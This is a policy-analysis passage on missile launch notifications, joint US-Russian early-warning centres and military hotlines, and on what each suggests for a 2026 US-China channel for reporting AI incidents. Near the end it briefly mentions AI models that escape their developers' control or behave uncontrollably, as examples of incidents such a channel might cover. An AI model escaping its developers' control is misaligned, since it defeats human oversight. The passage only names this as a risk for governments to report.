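| Agreement | Content of the notice | Lead time | Members | Record of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles | At least 24 hours | United States, Russia | No reported disruptions |
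| US-Russian memorandum, 2000 | Ballistic missiles that travel more than 500 km and rise above 500 km; all space launches | 24 hours to 30 days before a four-day window, and again within 48 hours after launch | United States, Russia | Never implemented |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | General class of missile or space rocket, launch window, launch area and direction | No deadline | 145 states, but not China, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel or Iran | Patchy |
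| India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours before a five-day window | India, Pakistan | Patchy; each complains of missing notices |
| China-Russia agreement, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in the other's direction; space launches | 24 hours to 30 days, and again within 48 hours after launch | China, Russia | Confidential |

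The memorandum of 2000 was the most ambitious of these, and it came with a plan to share warning data. It failed partly because of a dispute over missile defence. The Bush administration gave missile defence priority over the memorandum, and Russia refused to implement the memorandum while the United States went ahead with defences in Europe. The two governments also disagreed about funding, liability and tax. Negotiators had protected the 1988 agreement from this kind of dispute by separating it from START, which was still contested.

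The Hague Code is voluntary and open to all states. Russia began sending launch notices under it in 2004 and stopped in 2008. According to Arab News, Russia's foreign ministry complained that the United States was not announcing its ballistic missile tests and that about half the members failed to file the annual declarations the code also requires. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reported that Washington agreed to start sending notices in 2010, hoping that Moscow would resume. Only members see the notices, so outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since.

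India and Pakistan's agreement also bars either country from testing a missile within 40 kilometres of the border or letting one land within 75 kilometres of it. But the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired one that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not acknowledge the accident until 48 hours later. A rule requiring advance notice could not have helped, because the launch was unplanned, but a rule requiring notice immediately afterwards might have.

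The China-Russia agreement reflects Russian worries about geography. In most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles, the missile flies north or north-east, towards Russia, so China must announce launches to the west, north-west, north and north-east. Russia must announce launches to the north-east, east, south-east and south. Each government may also conduct up to two launches a year without announcing them in advance. Alberque and colleagues doubt that direction still matters much, because in 2021 China tested a weapon that could reach Russia even if launched away from it.

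### Which agreements survived New START

The 1988 agreement has no expiry date of its own, and the State Department maintained in 2025 that it was in force "independent of New START". Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) had written in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* that the agreement was legally binding because New START incorporated it. On that reading, the treaty's expiry in February 2026 would have been a serious matter for launch notices.

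Both governments appear to have acted accordingly. Russia said it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in February 2023. In May 2026, three months after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said it had notified the United States before testing its Sarmat intercontinental missile, according to Space War. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) describes the US-Russian, China-Russia and India-Pakistan arrangements as operational in August 2026, and the Hague Code also remains in operation. So of the five agreements in the table, only the memorandum of 2000 is not in use.

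The evidence comes mostly from the governments' own statements, because the notices are confidential. The absence of complaints is also some evidence of compliance, because each country would see a launch that the other had failed to announce, and each has readily accused the other of breaking agreements.

### Four launches

In January 1995, a rocket took off from the Norwegian coast to study the atmosphere. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the crews watching the warning radars, who took the rocket for an American nuclear missile. Acton and colleagues write that a single missile was enough to frighten them because Moscow feared that a large attack might begin with one or a few missiles aimed at its command posts. The alarm reached President Yeltsin within four minutes. In their account, Yeltsin activated the "nuclear briefcase" and ordered the missile forces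 to prepare to launch before the military worked out that the rocket was harmless.

The 1988 agreement did not apply, since Norway was not a party and the rocket was not a weapon. But the same failure could have happened under any of the five agreements in the table, because they cover only how one government notifies another. The Norwegian notice was lost after that step, between the receiving government and the people on shift.

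In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before firing the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notification system's designers had probably not imagined it being used for a real attack. Russia probably had no duty to give notice, because the 1988 agreement covers land-based missiles only if they can fly more than 5,500 kilometres. The Americans learned from the notice only that the attack was not aimed at them, but that is useful to a country whose satellites are about to see a large missile leave Russia. A state at war might not want to give a full day's warning, however, because the warning could reach its enemy. In this case, Washington could have passed it to Kyiv.

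China has no launch notification agreement with the United States and decides for itself which governments to notify. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. On 6 July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile about 7,000 kilometres from the South China Sea to the South Pacific. The table compares the notice different governments received.

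| Government | September 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 24 hours or less | Hours |
| Australia | The evening before, with few details | About 23 hours |
| Japan | Disputed | Hours |
| New Zealand | About 24 hours or less | Hours |
| France | Less than 24 hours | No report of notice |
| United Kingdom | Notice, by one account | No report of notice |
| Papua New Guinea and Taiwan | No report of notice | Notice, reportedly hours |

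Accounts differ on how much notice China gave of its 2024 launch. Japan said at the time that it had received none (Taipei Times 2024), but *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (Rodgers, Lin and Li 2026) lists Japan among five countries that had less than 24 hours' warning. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25* puts the interval at about 24 hours. Australian defence documents described by the Taipei Times (2025) record only "a planned activity" without specific details. New Zealand diplomats said that Pacific island nations received no notice. If notifications had a fixed form and channel, nobody would have to reconstruct these facts from leaks and press conferences.

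The 2026 notice was worse in some ways. New Zealand's foreign minister complained that it came only hours before the test. Liang (2026) reports in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* that China had also issued hazard warnings for a second launch, from the Bohai Sea, which it then cancelled. That missile would probably have flown over Japan.

On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called on all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. They argued in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by the Finnish Foreign Ministry, that notices do not constrain any country's military development. China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political" and said that China's voluntary notices did not oblige China to send more. Russia's foreign ministry called the American appeal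 untenable and said it was not addressed to Russia, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin promised dialogue on nuclear risks at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Alberque and colleagues think China may fear that launch notifications would help American intelligence prepare to watch its tests. Acton and colleagues reply that advance notice would add little to what American sensors already collect.

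### What a notice does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a notice can reassure and what happens when one goes missing. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a warning officer thinks the odds that a detected launch is an attack are 1 to 1,000. Governments announce 95% of harmless launches, and attackers send a false notice to cover 10% of attacks. If the officer finds a notice, the odds of an attack become

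(1 ÷ 1,000) × (0.10 ÷ 0.95) = 1 ÷ 9,500.

If there is no notice, they become

(1 ÷ 1,000) × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 18 ÷ 1,000,

which is a probability of nearly 2%. The notice makes an attack about nine times less likely than the officer first thought, and its absence makes an attack about eighteen times more likely. The next table varies the share of harmless launches that governments announce and keeps the other figures the same.

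| Harmless launches announced | Odds of an attack, with a notice | Probability of an attack, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 1 to 9,500 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 1 to 9,900 | 8.3% |

Raising the share of harmless launches that are announced from 95% to 99% hardly makes a notice more reassuring, but it makes an unannounced launch more than four times as alarming. Scares also become rarer, because only a fifth as many harmless launches go unannounced. A lost notice is therefore most dangerous where notices are most reliable. If China keeps announcing its Pacific tests, the United States will start to expect the announcements, and an unannounced test will be more worrying than it would have been in 2020.

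A crisis makes this much worse. Acton and colleagues expect leaders who already fear an attack to assume the worst about an ambiguous launch. If the officer starts from odds of 1 to 50 that a launch is an attack, the lack of a notification raises the probability to about 26%. The calculation leaves out the number of missiles and where they were heading, which the officer would also consider in practice.

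Some inexpensive changes could reduce this danger. The receiving government could confirm that a notice had reached its warning centre, and both governments could practise passing notices within their own countries as well as between capitals. The officer at the warning centre should also know which countries send notices and which launches they may omit, because a missing notice is less informative when a state is allowed two unannounced launches a year.

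The 10% figure for false notices is probably too high for an ordinary ballistic missile. If a notice gives an impact area in the Pacific and radars show the missile heading for Moscow, the deception lasts only minutes. Radar is a weaker check in two cases. The India-Pakistan agreement allows several launches within one window, and Alberque and colleagues worry that a surprise attack could be mixed in with a test. Boost-glide missiles, which release a gliding weapon that can manoeuvre, are harder to track to their targets. When Acton and colleagues examined the agreements in 2020, no government had promised to announce tests of these missiles.

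### Why launch notices lasted

Giving notice of a launch takes only a short message and reveals little beyond the timing, because a launch is a physical event that the other side will detect anyway. The other side can compare the message with its own sensor data, usually within days, and Acton and colleagues conclude that a notification agreement needs no separate verification system. A launch notice is therefore more credible than most messages that are this easy to send, since a government that announced a test and then attacked would be caught almost at once.

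These traits were not enough to ensure regular notices under the Hague Code. Russia suspended its notices, and the United States did not begin sending them until eight years after the code began. A country can see when another fails to announce a launch, but it may have no good way to make the other comply. The 1988 agreement has the advantage of having only two members, which have similar arsenals and benefit directly from each other's notices.

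Governments kept sending launch notices through the collapse of the Soviet Union, the invasion of Ukraine and the end of New START. This record does not show that the notices have prevented a war. Better evidence of their effect may never exist, because a false alarm that a notice prevents leaves no trace.

### Which AI matters could governments announce?

Military exercises are the closest match. Since 1989 the United States and Russia have had to give each other at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year, through the same centres. They could easily add to the notice that uncrewed aircraft will take part, much as the European Leadership Network has proposed for exercises with autonomous systems. This would make the exercise less alarming, and the other side could watch the aircraft, but it could not see whether AI had planned their routes or chosen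 their simulated targets.

Tests of warning systems have some of the same traits. Other countries cannot see a simulated attack inside a computer unless it escapes the test network and sets off an alert like the one a faulty chip caused in June 1980. Advance notice of a warning centre's test date might help a rival make sense of the resulting activity. The rival could confirm that nothing had happened, but not that a test had taken place. The notice would also reveal when the warning crews were likely to be busy.

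Outages are a fairly promising case for notification because a rule already exists. The 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of interference with their missile warning systems. They could agree that this includes a serious malfunction in software that merges sensor data. A rival might notice that a radar had stopped transmitting, but probably not that a program had failed. However, a government reporting an outage would be admitting that it could not see an attack coming. It would be much more willing to report a fault after repairing it. A late report would help to explain strange behaviour the day before, but would not calm a crisis under way.

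Launch notifications are a poor model for software updates. If a government announced that it would install new warning software on Tuesday, nobody outside could tell whether it did so, whether the new version did what the notice said, or whether engineers replaced it on Wednesday. A false notice might never be discovered. A rival would also learn nothing from silence, because it would not know that there had been an update to announce, whereas an officer who detects a launch knows to look for a notice.

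The everyday use of an AI model is even harder to announce, because it has no launch date or impact area. Perry World House argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations' training, doctrine and routines than on the abilities of any one model. An officer might gradually come to rely on the same program over years of use, without any single event that a government could report 24 hours ahead.

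## The Joint Data Exchange Center and shared early-warning data

The United States and Russia also tried to share live data from their warning sensors, a more ambitious step than announcing launches in advance. A temporary centre in Colorado did part of this for a few weeks around New Year 2000. The two presidents signed an agreement for a permanent successor, the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, which had a street address and a staffing plan but never opened.

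### The temporary centre in Colorado

The temporary centre was a response to the "Y2K bug". Many programs stored years as two digits, and nobody could be sure how all of them would behave when 99 became 00. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), experts worried that a faulty satellite component or radar program might falsely report an attack, though they did not expect the bug to launch a missile.

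Russia pulled out of the project in spring 1999 to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and returned that September after much American prodding. Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* adds that Russia had earlier proposed putting American officers in Moscow as well, but dropped the idea.

Eighteen or nineteen Russian officers, depending on the account, came to Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. Each crew had three officers from each country and two American military translators. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* describes their desks with computers, a large video display and a red telephone with a secure line to Russia. NORAD supplied the data from its nearby command post. Russia refused to contribute any electronic data, although officers in Moscow could report by telephone what they saw. If a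 launch appeared on the screens, the crew was supposed to discuss it and pass its findings to Moscow.

On 31 December, American satellites detected three Scud missiles that Russian troops had fired into Chechnya. The Scuds flew less than 500 kilometres, the minimum for launches the centre dealt with, so its procedures did not require the crew to act. An American official called such sightings routine. The crews detected no unexpected launches that night, and the main surprise was President Yeltsin's resignation.

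The centre showed that the officers could work together, but not how they would handle a suspicious launch. The Russian officers then went home, and the exchange of live data ended. Jon Wolfsthal, a nonproliferation expert, later told the Christian Science Monitor (*US and Russia nukes*) that the centre had built a lot of trust between the two countries' warning staffs.

### The plan for Moscow

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to exchange warning data continuously. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches* (1998) mentions a centre only as a possibility. Steinbruner points out in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that officials had done little preparation and both presidents were politically weak.

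The memorandum that Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed on 4 June 2000 was much more specific. Its text, in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), places the centre in a former kindergarten at 16 Tayninskaya Street in Moscow. The staff would consist of 16 Americans and 81 Russians, 62 of whom would be guards, cooks, cleaners and electricians. Two officers from each country would be on duty at all times, and an American and a Russian would run the centre with equal authority.

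Each country's data would appear on its own display, next to the other's. An official promised in the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement* that information would arrive within a minute. Asked why the two countries needed a shared room, the official replied that an officer unsure about a signal could ask a colleague they knew from daily work, who could call headquarters and have an answer within minutes.

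The governments agreed to report seven facts about a launch, much the same ones as in Colorado.

| Fact | Form of the report | What the report would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Time of launch | Hour and minute | Seconds |
| Place of launch | Latitude and longitude, to within about 2 km | A more exact position |
| Type | A general class, such as intercontinental missile | The model |
| Direction | Whole degrees | Fractions of a degree |
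| Impact area | A format to be agreed later | Unknown |
| Time of impact | Hour and minute, if known | Seconds |
| Number | Single or multiple | How many missiles |

Neither government would supply raw sensor readings or say which satellite or radar had made the detection. Steinbruner adds that the reports would not have included margins of error, so a Russian officer could not easily have compared an American report with Russian data. The rounding also matters, because over 10,000 kilometres an error of half a degree in direction moves a missile's path sideways by about 55 kilometres. For a commander, the most serious omission would have been the number of missiles, since "multiple" could mean two or two hundred.

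Coverage would have grown in three phases, starting with American and Russian long-range missiles and space rockets, then adding the two countries' shorter-range missiles. The last phase would have added launches by other countries, mostly those heading over American or Russian territory. Either government could also report any launch that it thought the other might misread. American officials had the Norwegian rocket of 1995 in mind when they wrote this provision, but it relied on each country correctly guessing what would frighten the other.

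### Why the centre never opened

In 2001, the official explanation for the center's delay was a dispute over taxes and liability. The memorandum had left both issues for later and prohibited construction until the governments agreed on liability. According to Fox News, Pentagon official Philip Jamison told a seminar that year that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the building work. Jamison thought testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the two governments settled these issues within two months.

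American officials feared that a concession on taxes and liability for one small building might set a precedent for the much larger programmes Washington was funding to secure nuclear weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union. Wolfsthal argued that these issues might matter to a State Department lawyer but were tiny next to the risk of nuclear war.

The legal dispute cannot be the whole explanation. In autumn 2006 the two governments settled the same questions for another, more contentious project, and American officials expected the centre to benefit. But in April 2007 two Russian officials said the centre's fate now depended on an American plan to station ten missile interceptors in Poland. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*, they indicated that Moscow would not risk revealing details of its warning system to a country that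 was deploying such defences. This surprised the Americans, who had thought only minor issues remained.

Missile defence does not fully explain the failure either. Clinton and Putin signed the memorandum during a dispute over missile defence, apparently because it was something they could still agree on. A few months after the warning about Poland, Putin offered to go ahead with the Moscow centre and build another in Brussels, according to the Arms Control Association. The Bulletin Online (2007) reported that Russia was proposing cooperation as an alternative to the Polish plan, and that this time Washington was not interested.

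Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general from Russia's nuclear forces, blamed the centre's delay on a lack of political will on both sides, which explains more of what happened than the other explanations do. George W. Bush's new administration put the agreement under review in 2001. When Bush first met Putin that June, there was no sign that either president tried to resolve the tax dispute, and local teenagers were reportedly using the empty building to drink in. That year a fire cut Russia's contact with its warning satellites, for one day or four depending on the account. The Arms Control Association's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* reported that the centre was still stalled over tax and liability exemptions.

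Most likely, no senior official cared enough to overrule the lawyers, and the delay lasted until the centre became a bargaining chip in a larger dispute. Worsening relations alone would not necessarily have stopped the Moscow centre. The Kosovo war had also stopped the Colorado project, but both governments returned to it within months because the year 2000 date change gave them a deadline, which the Moscow centre lacked.

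### Attempts to revive it

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev took up the idea in July 2009 and again in June 2010. *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) explains that the two governments had first wanted to support Russia's weak warning system but by then saw data sharing as a step towards cooperation on missile defence. The link to missile defence made the plan an issue in American domestic politics. Senator Susan Collins raised concerns that the administration was secretly negotiating limits on American defences, but the defense secretary denied that it was.

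In 2012 a group led by a former American national security adviser, a former head of Russian foreign intelligence and a former German defence minister proposed a much bigger arrangement, in which NATO and Russia would pool all their satellite and radar warning data in jointly staffed centres (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Obama and Putin exchanged letters the next year about sharing missile defence data, but Russia first wanted further assurances about American defences, according to The Moscow Times' *How to Break the Deadlock on Missile Defense*.

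The governments abandoned their efforts after Russia violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Alberque and colleagues concluded that broad, intrusive systems often fail while modest, clearly defined agreements last, so they now recommend expanding launch notifications.

### Whether it would have helped

The case for the centre rested on the gaps in Russia's warning network. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculates that Russia might not detect an American attack until about 20 minutes before the first missile landed. Confirmation from a second kind of sensor might not come until 10 to 17 minutes before impact. In most scenarios, the United States would have confirmation of a Russian attack 20 to 25 minutes before impact. A Russian officer alarmed by a single radar, as in 1995, could have learned from an American report that there was only one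 rocket and roughly where it would come down.

But the reassurance would have come from the country that Russia feared. Russian satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarines, so Russia would have relied on Washington to report an American submarine attack. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said at the seminar where Jamison spoke that Moscow would not rely on American information when relations were tense. A Cato Institute study calls the centre "inherently ineffective" for this reason and recommends helping Russia improve its own satellites.

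Some illustrative figures show how serious this problem is. Suppose that after an ambiguous radar signal in a crisis, a Russian officer puts the odds of an American attack at 1 to 50. When there is no attack, the American display works and shows no launches 99% of the time, and is out of order 1% of the time. An attacker would leave the display running but blank in 90% of cases and cut the feed in 10%. If the display is blank, the odds of an attack become

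(1 ÷ 50) × (0.90 ÷ 0.99) = 1 ÷ 55.

If the feed is dead, they become

(1 ÷ 50) × (0.10 ÷ 0.01) = 1 ÷ 5,

or a probability of about 17%. The feed would hardly calm the officer when it worked, and would be frightening when it broke. On an ordinary day, when the officer might start from odds of one to a million, even a dead feed would leave an attack extremely unlikely. Steinbruner's assessment is similar: the centre would probably have been modestly helpful in normal times and could have been dangerous in a confrontation.

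Steinbruner and Podvig drew opposite conclusions from this weakness. Steinbruner wanted both countries to share the radar signals, the infrared data and the algorithms that interpret them, so that both would see a launch at the same time and with the same precision. Podvig thought that extra links would make accidents more likely, for instance if one country detected an attack that the other did not report. Russian officers had learned to distrust their decaying system, and Podvig considered that distrust healthy. He would rather have taken warning systems out of the launch decision altogether.

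The training-tape alarm of 1979 supports Steinbruner on one point. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that American leaders recognised the alarm as false only when they looked at the raw satellite data. The Moscow centre would not have shared raw data. If a similar error had reached its screens, the Russian officers could have said that Russia had launched nothing, but they would have said the same during a real attack.

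The centre would have been most useful for launches by other countries, which neither Washington nor Moscow would usually have had a reason to hide. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, and Russian scientists simulated missiles fired by various countries in the Middle East and Europe, and found that the American and Russian early-warning systems would perform 20% to 70% better together than separately. Yet the memorandum postponed the sharing of data on such launches until the last phase. American officials confirmed that they would not have had to mention an Israeli missile that was not heading for Russia.

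### What carries over to AI

The two governments would not share raw radar and satellite readings even at a fairly friendly moment, so they are unlikely to share the software that now interprets those readings. A modern centre would probably exchange conclusions again. Its reports could include a confidence level and the kind of label Shanahan wants on AI-assisted assessments without revealing how the software works. Some governments might still object to sharing confidence levels, because an attacker could use them to learn which launches are hard for the system to recognise.

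Side-by-side displays are also reassuring only if the two systems fail in different ways. If both countries trained their programs on simulated attacks that shared a mistaken assumption, both displays might show the same false attack, and the officers would mistake the match for independent confirmation.

The legal problems would be at least as difficult. The two governments had already agreed that their export laws would apply to any transfer of equipment or technology to the Moscow centre, and advanced chips and AI models could easily raise more objections than desktop computers did. Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by settling tax, liability and export licences before the leaders sign, or by using existing buildings and equipment, as the $4.5 million Colorado centre did.

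The Colorado centre is an encouraging precedent, but it required little of Russia, which sent officers but shared no electronic data. Taking part was also easy because Y2K affected computers everywhere, so neither government had to admit that its own warning system was especially unreliable, and because everyone knew when the danger would arrive. A flaw in a software component that both countries use might create similar conditions, and they could staff a joint watch until engineers had fixed it. Most AI failures would be harder to handle this way, because they would occur in one country's system and at an unpredictable time.

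## The record of hotlines and the US-China channel for AI incidents

If a fault appears unexpectedly in one country's system, the two governments have no time to arrange joint monitoring and would have to use whatever link they already had. A hotline saves the hours an embassy might need to encode and deliver a message, and it assures the receiver that the message is genuine. But it cannot force the other government to answer, and it does not show whether an answer is true.

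### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams home through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August.

The original Washington-Moscow hotline was a set of teleprinters, though it is often pictured as a red telephone. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language. Written messages gave translators an exact text and leaders some time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour.

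The cable was fragile, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed through it. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. Fax machines, added in 1986, let leaders send maps, and secure email followed in 2008. These upgrades made delivery faster and more reliable, but neither government was ever obliged to use the link or reply.

The first crisis messages came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet forces might have mistaken the flight for an American intervention, so Johnson told Premier Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Johnson's message is the best precedent for reporting a fault in a warning system, because he was explaining a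 movement that the other side could see but might misread.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same link to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson replied about fifty minutes later that Washington was pressing Israel to stop, and he moved the American fleet closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day. The threat may have made Washington press harder, but Israel had already taken most of the ground it wanted, so it is hard to know how much the exchange achieved.

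The hotline played a smaller part in the October 1973 crisis than its reputation suggests. Leonid Brezhnev used it on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire Washington and Moscow had just arranged, and President Nixon promised to get Israel to stop. The next evening the Soviet ambassador telephoned Henry Kissinger with a more dangerous message, a letter from Brezhnev warning that Moscow might act alone. Before replying, American officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. They did not explain the alert over the hotline because they wanted Moscow to notice it and worry, which shows that a government will leave a hotline unused if it thinks ambiguity is useful.

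### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. The American ambassador, a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, called his contacts, but nobody would speak to him for about twelve hours. The direct line set up between the two presidents in 1998 did not help. China held the crew for 11 days.

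The American and Chinese militaries opened their own telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that the hotlines to Beijing had "just rung in an empty room". After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China refused.

China's defence ministry said in 2023 that it had refused a call from the United States because the US had used force against a civilian airship, in breach of international practice, and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation between the militaries. Chinese officials and scholars also make an older objection. They argue that the danger comes from American patrols close to China's coast, and that a reliable hotline would make the patrols safer to continue. Some compare a hotline to a seat belt for a speeding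 driver. On this view, refusing a call is a way to object to the patrols.

A third explanation, common among outside analysts, is that Chinese officers cannot speak for their government until the party leadership has settled on a position. It fits the delay in 2001, which looks more like indecision than protest. This explanation is the most worrying of the three for nuclear warning, because an officer who must wait for instructions cannot help in the first half-hour, even when relations are friendly.

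The American complaint is still serious, since a link that works only when relations are good will fail when the two governments need it. But neither case involved missiles or a false alarm. When the United States requested the call in 2023, the balloon was already in the sea, and China could refuse without much immediate risk. China might behave differently if an American officer called to ask about an apparent launch, but American planners would be unwise to count on it.

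### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a hotline between their directors of military operations since 1971, and the two offices normally use it every week. It did not prevent four days of fighting in May 2025. After India's first strikes on 7 May, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Indian director, tried to explain them to his counterpart. Ghai later said Pakistan had brusquely rejected the approach and warned of a severe response. Pakistan's military gave a similar account, saying it would talk only after it had retaliated.

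On the afternoon of 10 May, after each country had attacked the other's air bases, the Pakistani director called Ghai, and the two agreed that firing would stop in less than an hour and a half. India says this call produced the ceasefire. Pakistan gives much of the credit to American diplomacy, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Whoever is right, the officers had to set a time and pass it to their troops, and the hotline let them do that.

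Regular use evidently kept the line working, but it did not make Pakistan want to talk on 7 May. The same line was available when India mistakenly fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in 2022, but India did not give prompt notice.

### Whether hotlines reduce escalation

No systematic study appears to have measured whether hotlines make crises less likely to escalate. The evidence comes mainly from released messages, memoirs and interviews, and people who recall a successful call have reasons to overstate how well it went. Simply comparing countries with and without hotlines would mislead, because governments usually install them between enemies who already expect trouble. A better study would compare similar crises between the same two countries before and after a hotline opened, and would count attempted calls as well as completed ones, but there are probably too few such crises to give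 a firm answer. Researchers could also run crisis exercises in which randomly chosen teams get a hotline.

Some engineers are working on the narrower problem of a link that might not survive a war or a cyberattack. The Institute for Security and Technology describes its CATALINK project as an effort to build "a resilient global communications system", which would send short text messages between leaders using simple, openly designed equipment that does not depend on ordinary networks. It would be valuable if cables and satellites failed, but it would not have helped in 2001 or 2023, when the equipment worked and the people at the other end would not talk. Three of the institute's staff make a point more relevant to those cases in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

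### The agreement of September 2026

The US-China channel for AI incidents began as an American proposal. A few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at a bank's offices in New York. According to Lonergan, the Americans suggested a dialogue through which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry later said that this round of trade talks had included the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (Officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, without lasting results.)

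Each government then published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

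The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference could affect which incidents get reported. Bessent has described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving each country's "SI models", which suggests the most advanced general systems. A small program that sorts false missile tracks from real ones is AI, but few people would call it super intelligence. American officials could decide in good faith that the channel didn't cover a fault in such a program, while Chinese officials expected to hear about it.

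Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear what each government would have to tell the other. By mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

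The people involved appear to be economic officials. Bessent negotiated the channel, and the first talks took place inside a trade consultation. In October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and at what level, and the spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Trade officials may be the right people to discuss commercial models that escape their developers' control, but they do not run missile warning centres.

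China's foreign ministry said the two governments would also sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The ministry's one-page statement gave few details and did not connect the memorandum to AI. The public texts neither include nuclear systems in the AI channel nor exclude them. A fault in AI used for missile warning could therefore fall under both arrangements, or officials on each could assume the other covered it.

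The governments also want somewhat different things from the talks. Bessent said in November that the United States expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has ruled out any drift "toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry calls the United Nations the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The ministry also describes the bilateral dialogue as part of a relationship of "strategic stability", but the phrase refers to relations as a whole and is not evidence that nuclear forces are on the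 agenda.

The most specific Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Its article, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that officials first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time in September for such details. These are the right questions, and a reporting rule with consequences for breaking it would go well beyond any existing hotline. But the article's examples are models that escape or behave uncontrollably, not errors in military warning, and a social media account cannot make commitments for the Chinese government.

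### The exchange due in November

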